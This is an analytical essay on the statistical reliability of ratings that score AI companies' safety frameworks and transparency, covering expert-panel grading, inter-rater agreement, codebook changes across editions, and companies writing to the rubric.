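*Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) introduced the AI Pluralism Index, which scores AI providers on how far the people affected by AI can shape its goals, safeguards and use. Its four equally weighted parts are participation, inclusivity, transparency and accountability. The plan for the index includes almost all the checks described so far. Two coders will score a sample of the items in each release, and the team will report how well they agree. To test the ranking, the team plans to vary the indicators, leave out each part in turn and report Kendall's tau between the resulting rankings.

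The first results cover twelve organisations. OpenAI leads with 0.32 out of 1, Anthropic has 0.20, and Stability AI, Mistral and Google DeepMind have between 0.15 and 0.17. Six others, including Meta and UNICEF's innovation office, are near 0.14, and VinAI is last with 0.12. In the conference proceedings version, Mushkani again describes the checks but reports no agreement coefficient or value of tau, so readers can't tell whether Mistral would still rank above Meta with a second coder or with one part removed.

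The treatment of missing evidence is more informative. The published scores average only the indicators for which the team found evidence, and it found evidence for about 40% of them for OpenAI and 28% for Anthropic. The method also defines a lower bound, which counts every unknown indicator as zero, and an upper bound, which counts each one as a full point. If coverage is similar across the four parts, the bounds follow from the published figures:

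| | Published score | Coverage | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.32 | 40% | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic | 0.20 | 28% | 0.06 | 0.78 |

The ranges overlap almost completely, so missing evidence alone could reverse the order of the top two. The extremes are unlikely, since a company would have to follow every undocumented practice or none. Still, the bounds show how little is known about most of the practices the index counts. Mushkani recommends that organisations buying AI systems use the lower bound, and describes early comparisons as a baseline rather than a definitive ranking. Future releases are to include confidence intervals and report where ranks flip.

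### Tiers and places

The ratings support claims about tiers much better than claims about exact ranks. In SaferAI's rating, Anthropic and OpenAI have the strongest of the twelve frameworks under almost any weights, but whether Anthropic ranks above OpenAI, or Meta above Google DeepMind, depends on the weights. The bottom tier of Magic, Naver and Cohere is nearly as stable as the top one, except that Magic overtakes Microsoft and xAI if companies are judged by their worst dimension.

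The Future of Life Institute's panel also produced clear tiers. In the winter 2025 edition, the top three companies scored between 2.08 and 2.67, and the other five scored between 0.98 and 1.17, a range smaller than one grade step (D to D+, for example, is 0.3). In the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the top three kept their places, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the leaders' new scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, each within 0.07 of the winter figure. Meta and xAI may really have changed, but when scores are this close, a small change in a company or in the panel's opinion of it is enough to move it several places.

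The groups disagree about where the top tier ends. The panel's grades place Google DeepMind in it, while SaferAI scores the company 13 points below OpenAI. Only Anthropic and OpenAI are clearly at the top in both ratings.

SaferAI's finding that every framework falls well short of its benchmark is even more secure than the tiers. No company scored above 49% on any dimension. Because a weighted average can't exceed its highest component, changing the dimension weights couldn't raise any company's total above 49%, though more generous coders or different score levels could.

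## Grades given by expert panels

SaferAI has coders score 65 criteria, then combines the scores into a total using fixed weights. The Future of Life Institute leaves much more to judgement in its AI Safety Index. Experts read a file of evidence about each company, decide individually which evidence matters most, and award letter grades. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential.

### How the index produces a grade

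The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies. The Future of Life Institute chose them mainly from a public leaderboard of AI models, and made sure to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Its staff then collected evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who find faults in its models. The table shows how the indicators divide into six domains, with the grades of the three leading companies.

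| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | B- | B- |
| Overall | 37 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

The evidence runs to June 3, 2026 and comes from public material and a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey, and they took the top five places. Companies with better practices may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the reviewers more to credit and is itself one of the 37 indicators. Z.ai finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't answer.

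Seven reviewers, six academics and the head of an advocacy group, volunteered to do the grading, and all received the same grading sheets. The institute assigns domains by expertise, so not every reviewer grades every domain. A reviewer gives each company one grade per domain, not one per indicator, and no fixed weights apply within a domain.

The sheets describe what each letter means. For current harms, a B means "rare moderate failures" and a C means "occasional moderate failures", so a reviewer has to decide whether failures are rare or occasional. Reviewers can also add a plus or minus, which makes 13 possible grades, but the scale for current harms describes only five.

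The institute then converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and averages the six domain scores:

overall score = (D₁ + D₂ + … + D₆) / 6,

where each *D* is the average grade in one domain. The domains therefore have equal weights, even though the indicators within them don't have fixed ones. Reviewers don't have equal weights unless every domain has the same number of graders. One of three graders in a domain controls 1/18 of a company's overall score through that domain, while one of seven controls only 1/42. The institute's account of its grading doesn't say how many reviewers graded each domain.

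Converting the averages back to letters loses more information. The published letters seem to be rounded down, since Anthropic's 2.66 earns a C+ although it is 0.04 short of a B-. OpenAI's 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+, and the institute's report gives OpenAI a C in the scorecard but a C+ in the text. Axios reported the C, which is the same grade as Google DeepMind's.

### SaferAI's indicators without its scores

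The four indicators in the safety frameworks domain are SaferAI's four dimensions, from risk identification to risk governance. SaferAI let the Future of Life Institute use its evidence, but the institute's own panel did all the scoring, so the grades do not use SaferAI's percentages or weights. The pause policy counts for 3.25% of a company's total in the rating by Stelling and colleagues, but a reviewer on the institute's panel can base most of a framework grade on it.

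Unlike SaferAI's rating, which covers only the framework, the panel's grade for this domain also reflects other evidence. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no safety framework, yet each received a D-, partly because reviewers gave them credit for their dedicated safety teams. xAI, which has a framework, received a D, one step higher.

Reviewers' grades are easier to compare when they all use the same evidence file, but any mistake in the file can affect every grade. The file dates xAI's framework to August 20, 2025, although xAI had a newer version that December. Reviewers who relied on the file would all have graded the old text.

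### What the averages hide

A domain average of 2.0 could come from seven Cs, or from three As, one C and three Fs. In the first case the experts agree that the company is mediocre, but in the second they disagree sharply and only one of them gave the average grade. Readers can't tell from the published scores which case they are looking at.

They also can't reveal outliers. If one of seven reviewers changes a company's grade in one domain from C to F, the company's average for that domain falls by 2/7, or 0.29, which is about one grade step, but its overall score falls by only 0.05. A reviewer who was equally harsh in all six domains would lower the overall score by 0.29, more than the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

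The institute's written summary shows some disagreement among reviewers. On governance at the weaker companies, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all received an F for governance. If the institute rounds averages down, any average below 0.7 becomes an F. For example, two Fs and two D+ grades average 0.65, so half the graders could have passed a company that received an F.

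### Agreement on order and on level

Reviewers can agree on which company is better while disagreeing on how good either is. In this invented example, three reviewers grade three companies.

| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | A | B | C | 3.0 |
| Company B | B | C | D | 2.0 |
| Company C | C | D | F | 1.0 |

All three reviewers rank the companies in the same order, with the same gaps between companies. The reviewers differ only in severity, which is how low a reviewer's grades tend to be. The ranking is reliable, but whether company A receives an A or a C depends on which reviewer the institute asks.

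The intraclass correlation separates these kinds of agreement. It is the share of the variation in grades that comes from real differences between companies:

ICC = Vc / (Vc + Vr + Ve),

where *Vc* is the variance between companies, *Vr* the variance in reviewers' severity, and *Ve* the variance left over, which includes disagreements about particular companies. In the example *Vc* and *Vr* are both 1 and *Ve* is 0, so the ICC is 0.5. This version measures absolute agreement. Another version measures consistency by leaving out *Vr*, and here it equals 1. A panel that published both would tell readers whether to trust its ranking, its grades or both. Krippendorff's alpha alone would not, because it counts differences in severity as disagreement.

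A reviewer's severity matters more when reviewers skip domains. If reviewer 3 doesn't grade this domain, every company's average rises by half a point. The companies stay in the same order, but the domain looks stronger than one that reviewer 3 graded.

The institute concludes that existential safety is the industry's weakest domain. The low grades could partly reflect who gave them, if the strictest reviewers were more likely to choose or receive that domain. Strictness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Anthropic's D+ in existential safety is a full point below its next-lowest grade. The broader finding that no company earned better than a C+ also depends on how strict the reviewers were. A more lenient panel could have ranked the companies identically and given the leaders Bs.

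A missing reviewer can also change the companies' ranking if that person has an unusual opinion of one company. Suppose two of three reviewers consider two companies equal on governance and the third puts one of them a full grade ahead. Without the third reviewer, that company loses a lead of 0.33 in the domain and 0.06 overall.

### The halo effect

A halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression of a company influences the grades they give for separate qualities. For example, a reviewer who admires a company's research may interpret a vague passage in its safety framework generously. Berg and colleagues found a halo effect in ESG ratings.

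The panel's grades are similar across domains. When the letter grades are converted to numbers, the average correlation between pairs of domains across the nine companies is 0.85. It is 0.92 among the five domains other than current harms, and 0.72 between current harms and the others. The institute didn't publish these correlations, which are calculated from its rounded grades. A halo effect would produce this pattern, because current harms relies heavily on benchmark results, which leave less room for a general impression of the company to influence the grade.

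There are also explanations that don't imply flawed grading. A company that takes safety seriously will probably do well at both testing and governance, and one that publishes little will lose marks in every area. Benchmarks may measure something other than company policy.

Individual grades would help separate these explanations. If reviewer 1's governance grades predict reviewer 1's framework grades much better than they predict reviewer 2's framework grades, the extra similarity comes from the reviewer and not the companies. The institute could run this test without publishing anyone's grades. The gaps in the panel's coverage have some benefit, because having different experts grade different domains limits the halo effect.

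### OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind

OpenAI scored 0.27 points higher than Google DeepMind. To judge whether another seven similar experts would rank them in the same order, a reader needs to know how much the reviewers disagreed about the gap. How strict each reviewer was doesn't matter here, because a strict reviewer who grades both companies lowers both scores.

Suppose all seven reviewers graded both companies in every domain, and the gaps they saw had a standard deviation of 0.7. This figure is an assumption, equal to about two grade steps, and the real one is unknown. The standard error of the average gap would be

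0.7 / √7 = 0.26,

so the lead would be about as large as its own standard error. With only seven reviewers, the 95% interval would run from −0.38 to 0.92, which includes a clear lead for Google DeepMind. The standard deviation would have to be below about 0.29 for the interval to exclude a tie. Google DeepMind's lead over Meta, at 0.69, would just pass the test even with the assumed 0.7.

OpenAI's letter grades are at least as high as Google DeepMind's in all six domains. This consistency is weaker evidence for OpenAI's lead if many of the same people graded several domains, because the six results are then not independent.

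A high intraclass correlation (ICC) also wouldn't show that a panel can rank two companies with neighbouring scores, because it can come from very reliably telling apart companies as far apart as Anthropic and Mistral. Under the same assumption, the consistency ICC for averages of seven reviewers would be about 0.95, because the nine companies' scores range so widely, from 0.33 to 2.66.

### Discretion and confidentiality

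The best argument for giving experts discretion is that they can see how pieces of evidence affect each other. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. A reviewer can decide that such conduct makes the policy nearly worthless, whereas a fixed average would score the policy and the conduct separately. The panel also judged xAI's risk thresholds "effectively non-binding" because its framework gives nobody defined authority to act on them. A coder scoring one criterion at a time could easily miss that connection.

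Because reviewers choose their own weights, they can agree on all the facts and still give very different grades. Suppose two reviewers think a company deserves an A for its written policy and a D for its record. If one puts 80% of the weight on the policy and the other puts 80% on the record, their domain grades are 3.4 and 1.6, roughly a B+ and a C-. The institute acknowledges this tension between discretion and consistency. It invites reviewers to explain on the grading form how they weighted the indicators, but the comment is optional.

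Grading every indicator would show whether reviewers disagree about evidence or weights. But a reviewer who covered the whole index would have to give 333 grades instead of the current 54, which is a lot to ask of volunteers. A reasonable compromise would be to collect indicator grades only for safety frameworks, where there are four indicators for each of the nine companies.

Confidentiality may make reviewers more candid. A professor whose students hope to work at an AI company, or who needs access to its models, might hesitate to fail it publicly. Companies also can't pressure a reviewer over a grade they can't see. The protection is partial, since the institute names its reviewers and its website quotes two of them criticising the industry. One of them, David Krueger, calls companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous".

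Anonymised grades could preserve most of this protection, but replacing names with numbers might not be enough. With seven known reviewers, readers could easily match consistently severe grades to someone's public statements. Shuffling the reviewer numbers separately for each domain would make that harder while still letting readers calculate spread, severity and the ICC within each domain. Shuffling would also prevent outsiders from testing for a halo effect, so the institute would have to report that result itself.

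In a domain with only two or three graders, even shuffled grades might reveal who gave them, so the institute could publish just the number of graders and the ICC. It could publish at least these two figures for every domain with little risk to anyone. Unlike SaferAI, it already has the data it needs, provided that the reviewers graded separately.

### Surveys, Delphi rounds and audits

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* offers a more structured way to use expert judgement. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung divide its seven criteria into three groups and write its 21 indicators as questions.

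| Group | Criteria | Example of a question for graders |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility, robustness | Does the framework include adequate safety margins? |
| Adherence | Feasibility, compliance, empowerment | Is it clear who is responsible for implementation? |
| Assurance | Transparency, external scrutiny | Do third parties audit how the company applies the framework? |

Graders assess each criterion separately, so a framework receives seven grades, whereas the Future of Life Institute's panel gives one. The rubric's designers advise against an overall grade, because a framework with As on five criteria and Fs on credibility and robustness would not deserve praise. For readers who want a total, the designers suggest multiplying the scores for the three groups of criteria, each with its own weight. The weights in that formula multiply every framework's total by the same constant,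 so they can't affect the ranking. To affect it, they would have to be exponents, as in a weighted geometric mean.

The designers doubt that graders would be consistent, especially in the middle grades. They regard some vagueness as desirable because nobody can yet specify exactly what a good framework contains. But the vagueness means graders need expertise in AI safety, which limits how many people can grade.

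Their simplest proposal is a survey of independent experts, ideally more than 20, that reports the average grade for each criterion and, optionally, the variance and the graders' reasons. The institute's panel resembles a small version of this survey but does not report the variance. Adding graders would help only modestly. With the assumed standard deviation of 0.7, it would take almost 30 graders to establish a lead of 0.27 points.

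In a Delphi study, experts first grade separately, then see the combined grades and anonymous summaries of each other's reasons, discuss them in a workshop and revise their grades. They can repeat the process, but don't have to reach consensus. Discussion can correct mistakes, such as overlooking a clause. But Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, citing W. Aspinall's article on expert advice in *Nature*, warn that participants may move towards the views of the "leading" experts instead of the strongest arguments.

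Agreement after the discussion can't show which of these happened. Suppose five experts initially grade a framework 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

| | First round | All move halfway to the average | All move halfway to the expert who gave a 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1 | 4, 3.5, 3, 2.5, 2 |
| Average | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Standard deviation | 1.58 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The spread halves in both cases, but in the last column one influential expert raised the result by a whole letter. A Delphi panel should therefore publish the grades from every round, with the reasons people gave for changing their minds.

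Surveys and Delphi studies can't fix a problem with the evidence itself. The Future of Life Institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. The rubric's third method, an audit, would give graders access to confidential documents and interviews with staff. Audits take longer and may cost more, and they work only if the company cooperates. The auditors would also probably have to sign non-disclosure agreements, so readers might get a better-informed grade but see less of the evidence for it.

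## Comparing scores across versions of a text and a codebook

Most groups that score AI companies do so more than once. A score can change because the company changed, because the researchers rewrote the codebook, or because different coders applied it. Readers tend to attribute the change to the company.

Suppose a codebook has ten yes-or-no criteria and a company's framework passes six. A year later the framework is unchanged, but the researchers have tightened two of the criteria it passed. A pause policy now needs a trigger that outsiders can check, and outside testing has to happen before release. A new coder also fails the framework on a third criterion because of the phrase "where appropriate", which the first coder had accepted.

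| Text | Codebook | Coder | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | First | 60% | – |
| New (identical) | Old | First | 60% | 0 |
| New (identical) | New | First | 40% | −20 |
| New (identical) | New | Second | 30% | −10 |

Readers who see only the published scores, 60% and 30%, will conclude that the company gave up half of its commitments. To divide the change properly, let S(T, B, C) be the score that coders C give to text T under codebook B. Then

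S(T₂, B₂, C₂) − S(T₁, B₁, C₁) = [S(T₂, B₁, C₁) − S(T₁, B₁, C₁)] + [S(T₂, B₂, C₁) − S(T₂, B₁, C₁)] + [S(T₂, B₂, C₂) − S(T₂, B₂, C₁)].

The brackets contain, in order, the effects of the text, the codebook and the coders. Two editions of a rating supply only the first and last scores in the chain, so the two in between require extra coding.

The sizes of the text effect and the codebook effect can depend on which one researchers calculate first. Suppose the company had given its pause policy a checkable trigger. This change would add no points under the old codebook, because the framework already passed that criterion, but it would add 10 points under the new one. The published score would still fall, from 60% to 40%, although the text had become stronger. Researchers should report the effect of the text under both codebooks when the results differ.

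### The transparency index's three averages

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure rather than commitment, but its three editions illustrate the difficulty of comparing scores across versions. The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025.

The 100 indicators stayed the same in 2024, but the team changed how it gathered information. In 2023 it scored only what companies had already published. In 2024 it asked companies to submit reports, in which they could publish information for the first time. According to Wan and colleagues, companies disclosed something new on 16.6 indicators on average, which explains much of the 21-point rise. The rise is real because the information did become public, but a company that would have disclosed it in 2023 if asked scored zero on those indicators that year.

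The 2025 edition kept only nine indicators unchanged. The team derived another 36 from old ones by modifying, splitting or merging them, and wrote 55 new ones. Some changes made points harder to earn. A company could once get a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even one as broad as "text generation", but it now has to list the capabilities it optimised for in the later stages of training. Other changes made points easier to earn. Companies need to name only their five largest sources of each kind of data. A company that lacks a figure, such as the energy a cloud provider used to train its model, can earn the point by saying so and naming the provider. So it is not obvious whether the new codebook is stricter overall.

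The companies changed too. The table uses the published scores to divide the fall in the average into parts, a calculation that Wan and colleagues don't make.

| Companies averaged | Year | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 | 2024 | 58 | – |
| The nine also scored in 2025 | 2024 | About 55 | −3 |
| The same nine | 2025 | 49 | −6 |
| All 13 | 2025 | 41 | −8 |

About 11 points of the 17-point fall came from the change in which companies the index scored. Nearly half of the fall came from adding Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged less than 22. Those 11 points are not evidence that any company became less open.

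The six-point fall among the other nine companies still has several causes. All nine wrote their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral didn't in 2025. Companies that wrote reports in 2025 scored about twice as high as those that didn't. Part of that gap probably reflects real differences in openness. On six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as released code or terms of use, companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5. Most companies had also chosen a newer flagship model, so the two editions often describe different products.

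Wan and colleagues list these complications but still conclude that transparency has declined and that the progress of 2024 has been reversed, noting that seven of the nine companies scored lower. However, the average doesn't show how much the changes differed between companies. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. Neither a general decline in the industry nor a stricter codebook explains IBM's score of 95, the highest in the index's history.

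Specific disclosures are better evidence, because a reader can compare what a company wrote in each year about the same subject.

| Company | Subject | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Size of training data | 1.2 trillion tokens | Nothing |
| OpenAI | Provider of computing power | Microsoft Azure | Nothing |
| Meta | Training hardware | 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips | Type of chip and hours of use, but not the number of chips |
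| Amazon | How it numbers and replaces versions | A description, with a promise to notify customers | No public protocol |
| Mistral | Weights of its flagship model | Open | Closed |

Companies did withdraw this information about their main models, regardless of any changes to the codebook. A company's total score can therefore rise even as it discloses less about a particular subject. AI21 Labs scored 41 points higher in 2025 than in 2023, yet it stopped disclosing the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training. The table gives only examples, so it can't establish that companies withdrew more information than they added.

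The nine unchanged indicators could be combined into a smaller score that is comparable across all three years. This score would be too coarse for individual companies, since each indicator would count for 11 points. If coders get about 6% of scores wrong, as their rate of disagreement in 2025 suggests, the typical error in one company's change between two years would also be about 11 points. Averaged over nine companies, the error would be about 4 points, small enough that a large change across the group would be detectable.

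### Coding the changes themselves

Subtracting one score from another also subtracts one set of coding errors from another. If the errors in both scores have a standard deviation σ and a correlation r, the standard deviation of the error in the difference is

σ√(2(1 − r)).

If the errors in the two scores are independent (r = 0), the difference between the scores is about 1.4 times as uncertain as either score. If a coder makes nearly the same mistakes both times (r = 0.9), most of the error cancels and the difference is less than half as uncertain as either score.

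Coders can come close to this by comparing the two versions directly and recording only what changed. Zhu did this for a minor revision of Anthropic's policy, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found 56 commitments intact, four weakened and one added. Suppose coders had judged separately whether each commitment in each version was firm, and got 10% wrong. They would assign 121 codes, 60 for version 3.0 and 61 for version 3.1, and the typical error in the difference between their two counts would be √(121 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3.3 commitments, although only five had changed. If they coded only those five, they would assign nine codes, two for each weakened commitment and one for the new one, and the typical error would be 0.9.

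Zhu's main analysis covers larger revisions. The corpus contains every public version Zhu could retrieve of twelve developers' frameworks, a total of 43 texts. Seven developers had issued more than one labelled version, and Zhu traced twelve of their revisions commitment by commitment. xAI made four of these revisions and published no changelog, announcement or other account of what it had changed. The other six developers made the remaining eight, each of which came with such an account.

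For each revision, Zhu matched every commitment in the earlier text with the passage in the later text that governed the same subject, if there was one, and then searched the later text for new commitments. A change counts as material if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who carries it out, how strongly it obliges the company, how much it requires the company to disclose, or what follows from a test result. Renumbering doesn't count, nor does rewording that leaves a commitment equally strong. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is material, but dropping one of several examples after "such as" is not.

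The next step was to test whether developers had announced each material change, meaning that somebody who read only the developer's own account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for models at its high-risk threshold and stated this in its changelog, so the change counts as announced. Microsoft extended the interval between reviews of its framework from six months to twelve, but its changelog entry was only "adjusting the update cadence", which counts as a partial announcement. OpenAI replaced a promise to continue enabling outside research and government access with a discretionary clause, and did not mention this in any of the twelve items in its changelog.

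In the table, "weakened" includes commitments that a developer removed or moved to another document.

| Revision | Material changes | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Not fully announced | Not mentioned at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
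| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |

Across the eight revisions, developers did not fully announce 64% of material changes (95% interval 59% to 69%) and did not mention 30% at all (26% to 35%). These intervals are probably too narrow, because changes in the same revision share an author and a changelog. If each revision counts as one observation, the average share of changes not fully announced is 66%, with an interval of about 56% to 76%.

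The figures also exclude the revisions with the best and worst disclosure. Anthropic published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for five other revisions, and Zhu counts those as fully disclosed. xAI's four revisions contained 88 material changes, and counting all of them as unannounced would raise the two rates to 71% and 43%.

### Which way the texts moved

Zhu reports that 75% of changes to existing commitments were weakenings (interval 70% to 80%), but this figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If the new commitments count as strengthenings, weakenings make up 48% of all material changes across the twelve revisions. Neither percentage measures how much weaker or stronger the frameworks became, because both count every change equally. For example, Meta's revision contains more strengthenings than weakenings, but one of the weakenings is the loss of its "Do not release" rule.

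Developers failed to fully announce 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings, a difference that would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the changes were independent. The pattern appears in seven of the eight revisions, though some of them contain only two or four strengthenings. It nearly disappears if partial announcements count as disclosure, since developers left 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings unmentioned. They apparently named the subject of a weakening about as often as that of a strengthening, but were less likely to say which way the commitment had changed. Google DeepMind, for example, removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for how far AI had accelerated AI development, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu draws no conclusion about the developers' intent.

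Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words, yet it announced only a third of the changes in full. Accounts with more separate items tended to miss fewer changes (a rank correlation of −0.58), but with only eight revisions, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. The share of changes not fully announced was 61% for itemised changelogs and 70% for narrative accounts, a difference that could also easily be chance.

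Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list every material change and its direction. California requires a justification for material modifications, and the EU's code of practice requires a changelog explaining how and why a framework changed, but a company can satisfy either requirement with a general description. A complete list would also help anyone rescoring a framework, although they would still have to check it.

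Zhu's results lack an independent human coder. Even with one, direct comparison would not measure how strong a text was to begin with, so losing two of three firm promises would look the same as losing two of 30. A new exit clause can also weaken many commitments without changing their wording, but a count of changes may record it only once.

### SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute

SaferAI presents its rating as a baseline for tracking companies, and Stelling and colleagues say they keep their methodology "fixed over time". This can apply only from their later rating onwards, since the first used different documents and a different scale. When a company updated its framework during the assessment, they rescored only the affected criteria and checked the other companies' scores for consistency. Keeping the old scores for unaffected criteria avoids adding new coding errors where the text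 hadn't changed.

Their finding that some commitments weakened is therefore better supported than a comparison of two editions would be. It is based on particular passages that one team read under one codebook. Google DeepMind's framework, for instance, replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function". However, the coders knew which text was newer, and people who expect companies to weaken their commitments may read an ambiguous edit as a weakening.

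Even with a fixed codebook, a score for one version of a text may not hold for the next. SaferAI's score of 34% for Anthropic applies to version 2.2 of its policy, not to version 3. Zhu found 56 weakenings between versions 2.2 and 3.0, so 34% may be too high for the newer text. But nobody can convert those weakenings into percentage points, and some of the 26 additions might earn credit on SaferAI's criteria. Anthropic's case is not unusual, since six of the twelve companies had replaced the frameworks that the study scored by July 2026.

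Researchers also have to decide which document to track, since companies can move commitments from one document to another. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, but Stelling and colleagues scored its Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive.

Even a version number may not identify a single text, because developers sometimes replace a file without giving it a new label. Zhu found nine such cases. Most of the edits were trivial, but Meta's 2025 replacement narrowed its framework's scope to exclude models that merely matched the most advanced ones. A published score should therefore come with the date of the scored file and a stored copy.

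The Future of Life Institute publishes grade trends for its AI Safety Index. For the summer 2026 edition, it kept 35 indicators, added two and changed its panel of reviewers. The two new indicators may have little effect, but outsiders can't calculate it because reviewers choose their own weights. The change of panel could matter more. If seven people grade every domain and one is replaced by someone who grades a full letter lower, every company's overall score falls by 0.14. The three leading companies' scores moved by no more than 0.07 between the winter and summer editions, so a change of reviewers could easily hide a real change in their conduct or be mistaken for one.

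A stricter panel can't by itself explain why Meta overtook xAI, because it would lower both companies' scores. The institute could test its trends by recalculating them using only scores from reviewers who served on both panels.

### Separating the causes

Bridge coding means scoring the same texts under the old and new codebooks. Because the texts are identical, any difference in scores comes from the codebook, as long as the same coders do both. In the opening example, bridge coding would show that the new codebook lowered the company's score by 20 points.

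The researchers should publish the difference for each company, because an average correction can be badly wrong for some. If a new codebook lowers scores by 4 points on average, but by 10 for companies with vague frameworks and not at all for the rest, subtracting 4 from every old score would create false changes for every company. Bridging all twelve of SaferAI's frameworks would take another 780 scores. A team could save work by bridging only the criteria it had rewritten.

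Bridging would be harder for the transparency index. The team could score the 2024 reports on the 2025 indicators, but nobody asked companies in 2024 about many of the new subjects, so the old reports would score low for that reason alone. Scoring the 2025 reports on the old indicators would put the newer reports at a disadvantage instead. Bridging would work best for the 36 indicators that the team derived from earlier ones.

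Researchers can avoid this difficulty by keeping a fixed core of criteria word for word and scoring it separately, while revising the other criteria freely. The core has to be large and varied enough to represent the full set, and the researchers should choose it before they see which criteria would help or hurt particular companies. The core will also become outdated, because it can't cover topics that are added later. The first edition of the transparency index had nothing on protocols for AI agents, so a core chosen then would still omit them. Publishing the core and full scores side by side gives readers both a comparable series and an up-to-date one.

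Neither method deals with coders' expectations. A team can reduce their influence by removing names, dates and version numbers before coding. This rarely works with whole frameworks, because an experienced coder will recognise Anthropic's terminology. Hiding these details is more practical with pairs of passages. The team shows coders the old and new wording in random order and asks which binds the company more. A coder who expects companies to weaken their promises can't act on that expectation without knowing which passage came later.

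Coders' standards can also drift, perhaps because better frameworks have raised their expectations. Mixing old texts into each new round of coding will reveal this. Suppose coders once marked 60 of 100 commitments as firm and now mark 50 of the same 100 that way, downgrading 12 and upgrading two. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time, so the coders have almost certainly become stricter. The team should then recode the old texts it wants to compare, because subtracting ten points from every framework's score would assume that the drift affected all of them equally.

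Language models make this kind of recoding easy, but changing the model can change the scores, just as changing a human coder can. On a sample of 50 commitments, Zhu's own codes put the share of changes not fully announced at 58%, while two other models' codes put it at 52% and 55%. The share of weakenings was 85%, 78% and 77%, respectively. A team that switched models between editions could therefore report a fall of several points even if the texts and the codebook had stayed the same.

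## Companies that write to the rubric

A company may also change its framework because it has read the codebook. SaferAI publishes its criteria, checklists and weights, so a company can estimate how much a new paragraph will raise its score before writing it.

Reactivity means that people change their behaviour because they know somebody is measuring it. *Rankings and Reactivity* (Espeland and Sauder, 2007) studies it in American law schools, which the magazine U.S. News ranks. It describes two ways rankings change schools. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which applicants and donors treat a small difference in rank as a real difference between schools, and their decisions then make it real. The other is commensuration, which turns different qualities into amounts on one scale, so a school with an unusual mission may just look worse.

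Some schools also gamed the figures, for instance by giving temporary jobs to their own unemployed graduates. U.S. News and the American Bar Association later tightened the reporting rules, so that a job in a beauty salon no longer counts the same as one in a law firm. In *engines of anxiety* (2016), an article on the pair's later book, Sauder is not optimistic about such fixes and calls the process "a continual game" in which people find ways around each improvement.

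An AI company can respond to a rating by improving its practice, by describing existing practice better, or by adding words only to earn points. A company might add a passage on internal searches for unknown risks and raise its score on SaferAI's criterion for such searches from 0% to 50%.

| Response | Practice before | Practice after | Gain in total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | No such searches | Regular searches | 1.75 points |
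| Better disclosure | Regular searches | Regular searches | 1.75 points |
| Wording for points | No such searches | No such searches | 1.75 points |

The score rises by the same amount in each case, but whether the gain is deserved depends on what the score is meant to measure. A transparency score should reward better disclosure. If the score measures how binding a commitment is, the company's motive doesn't matter, because a promise made for publicity can be just as binding. Wording chosen to earn points is a problem for that kind of score only if it satisfies the checklist without narrowing what the company may do.

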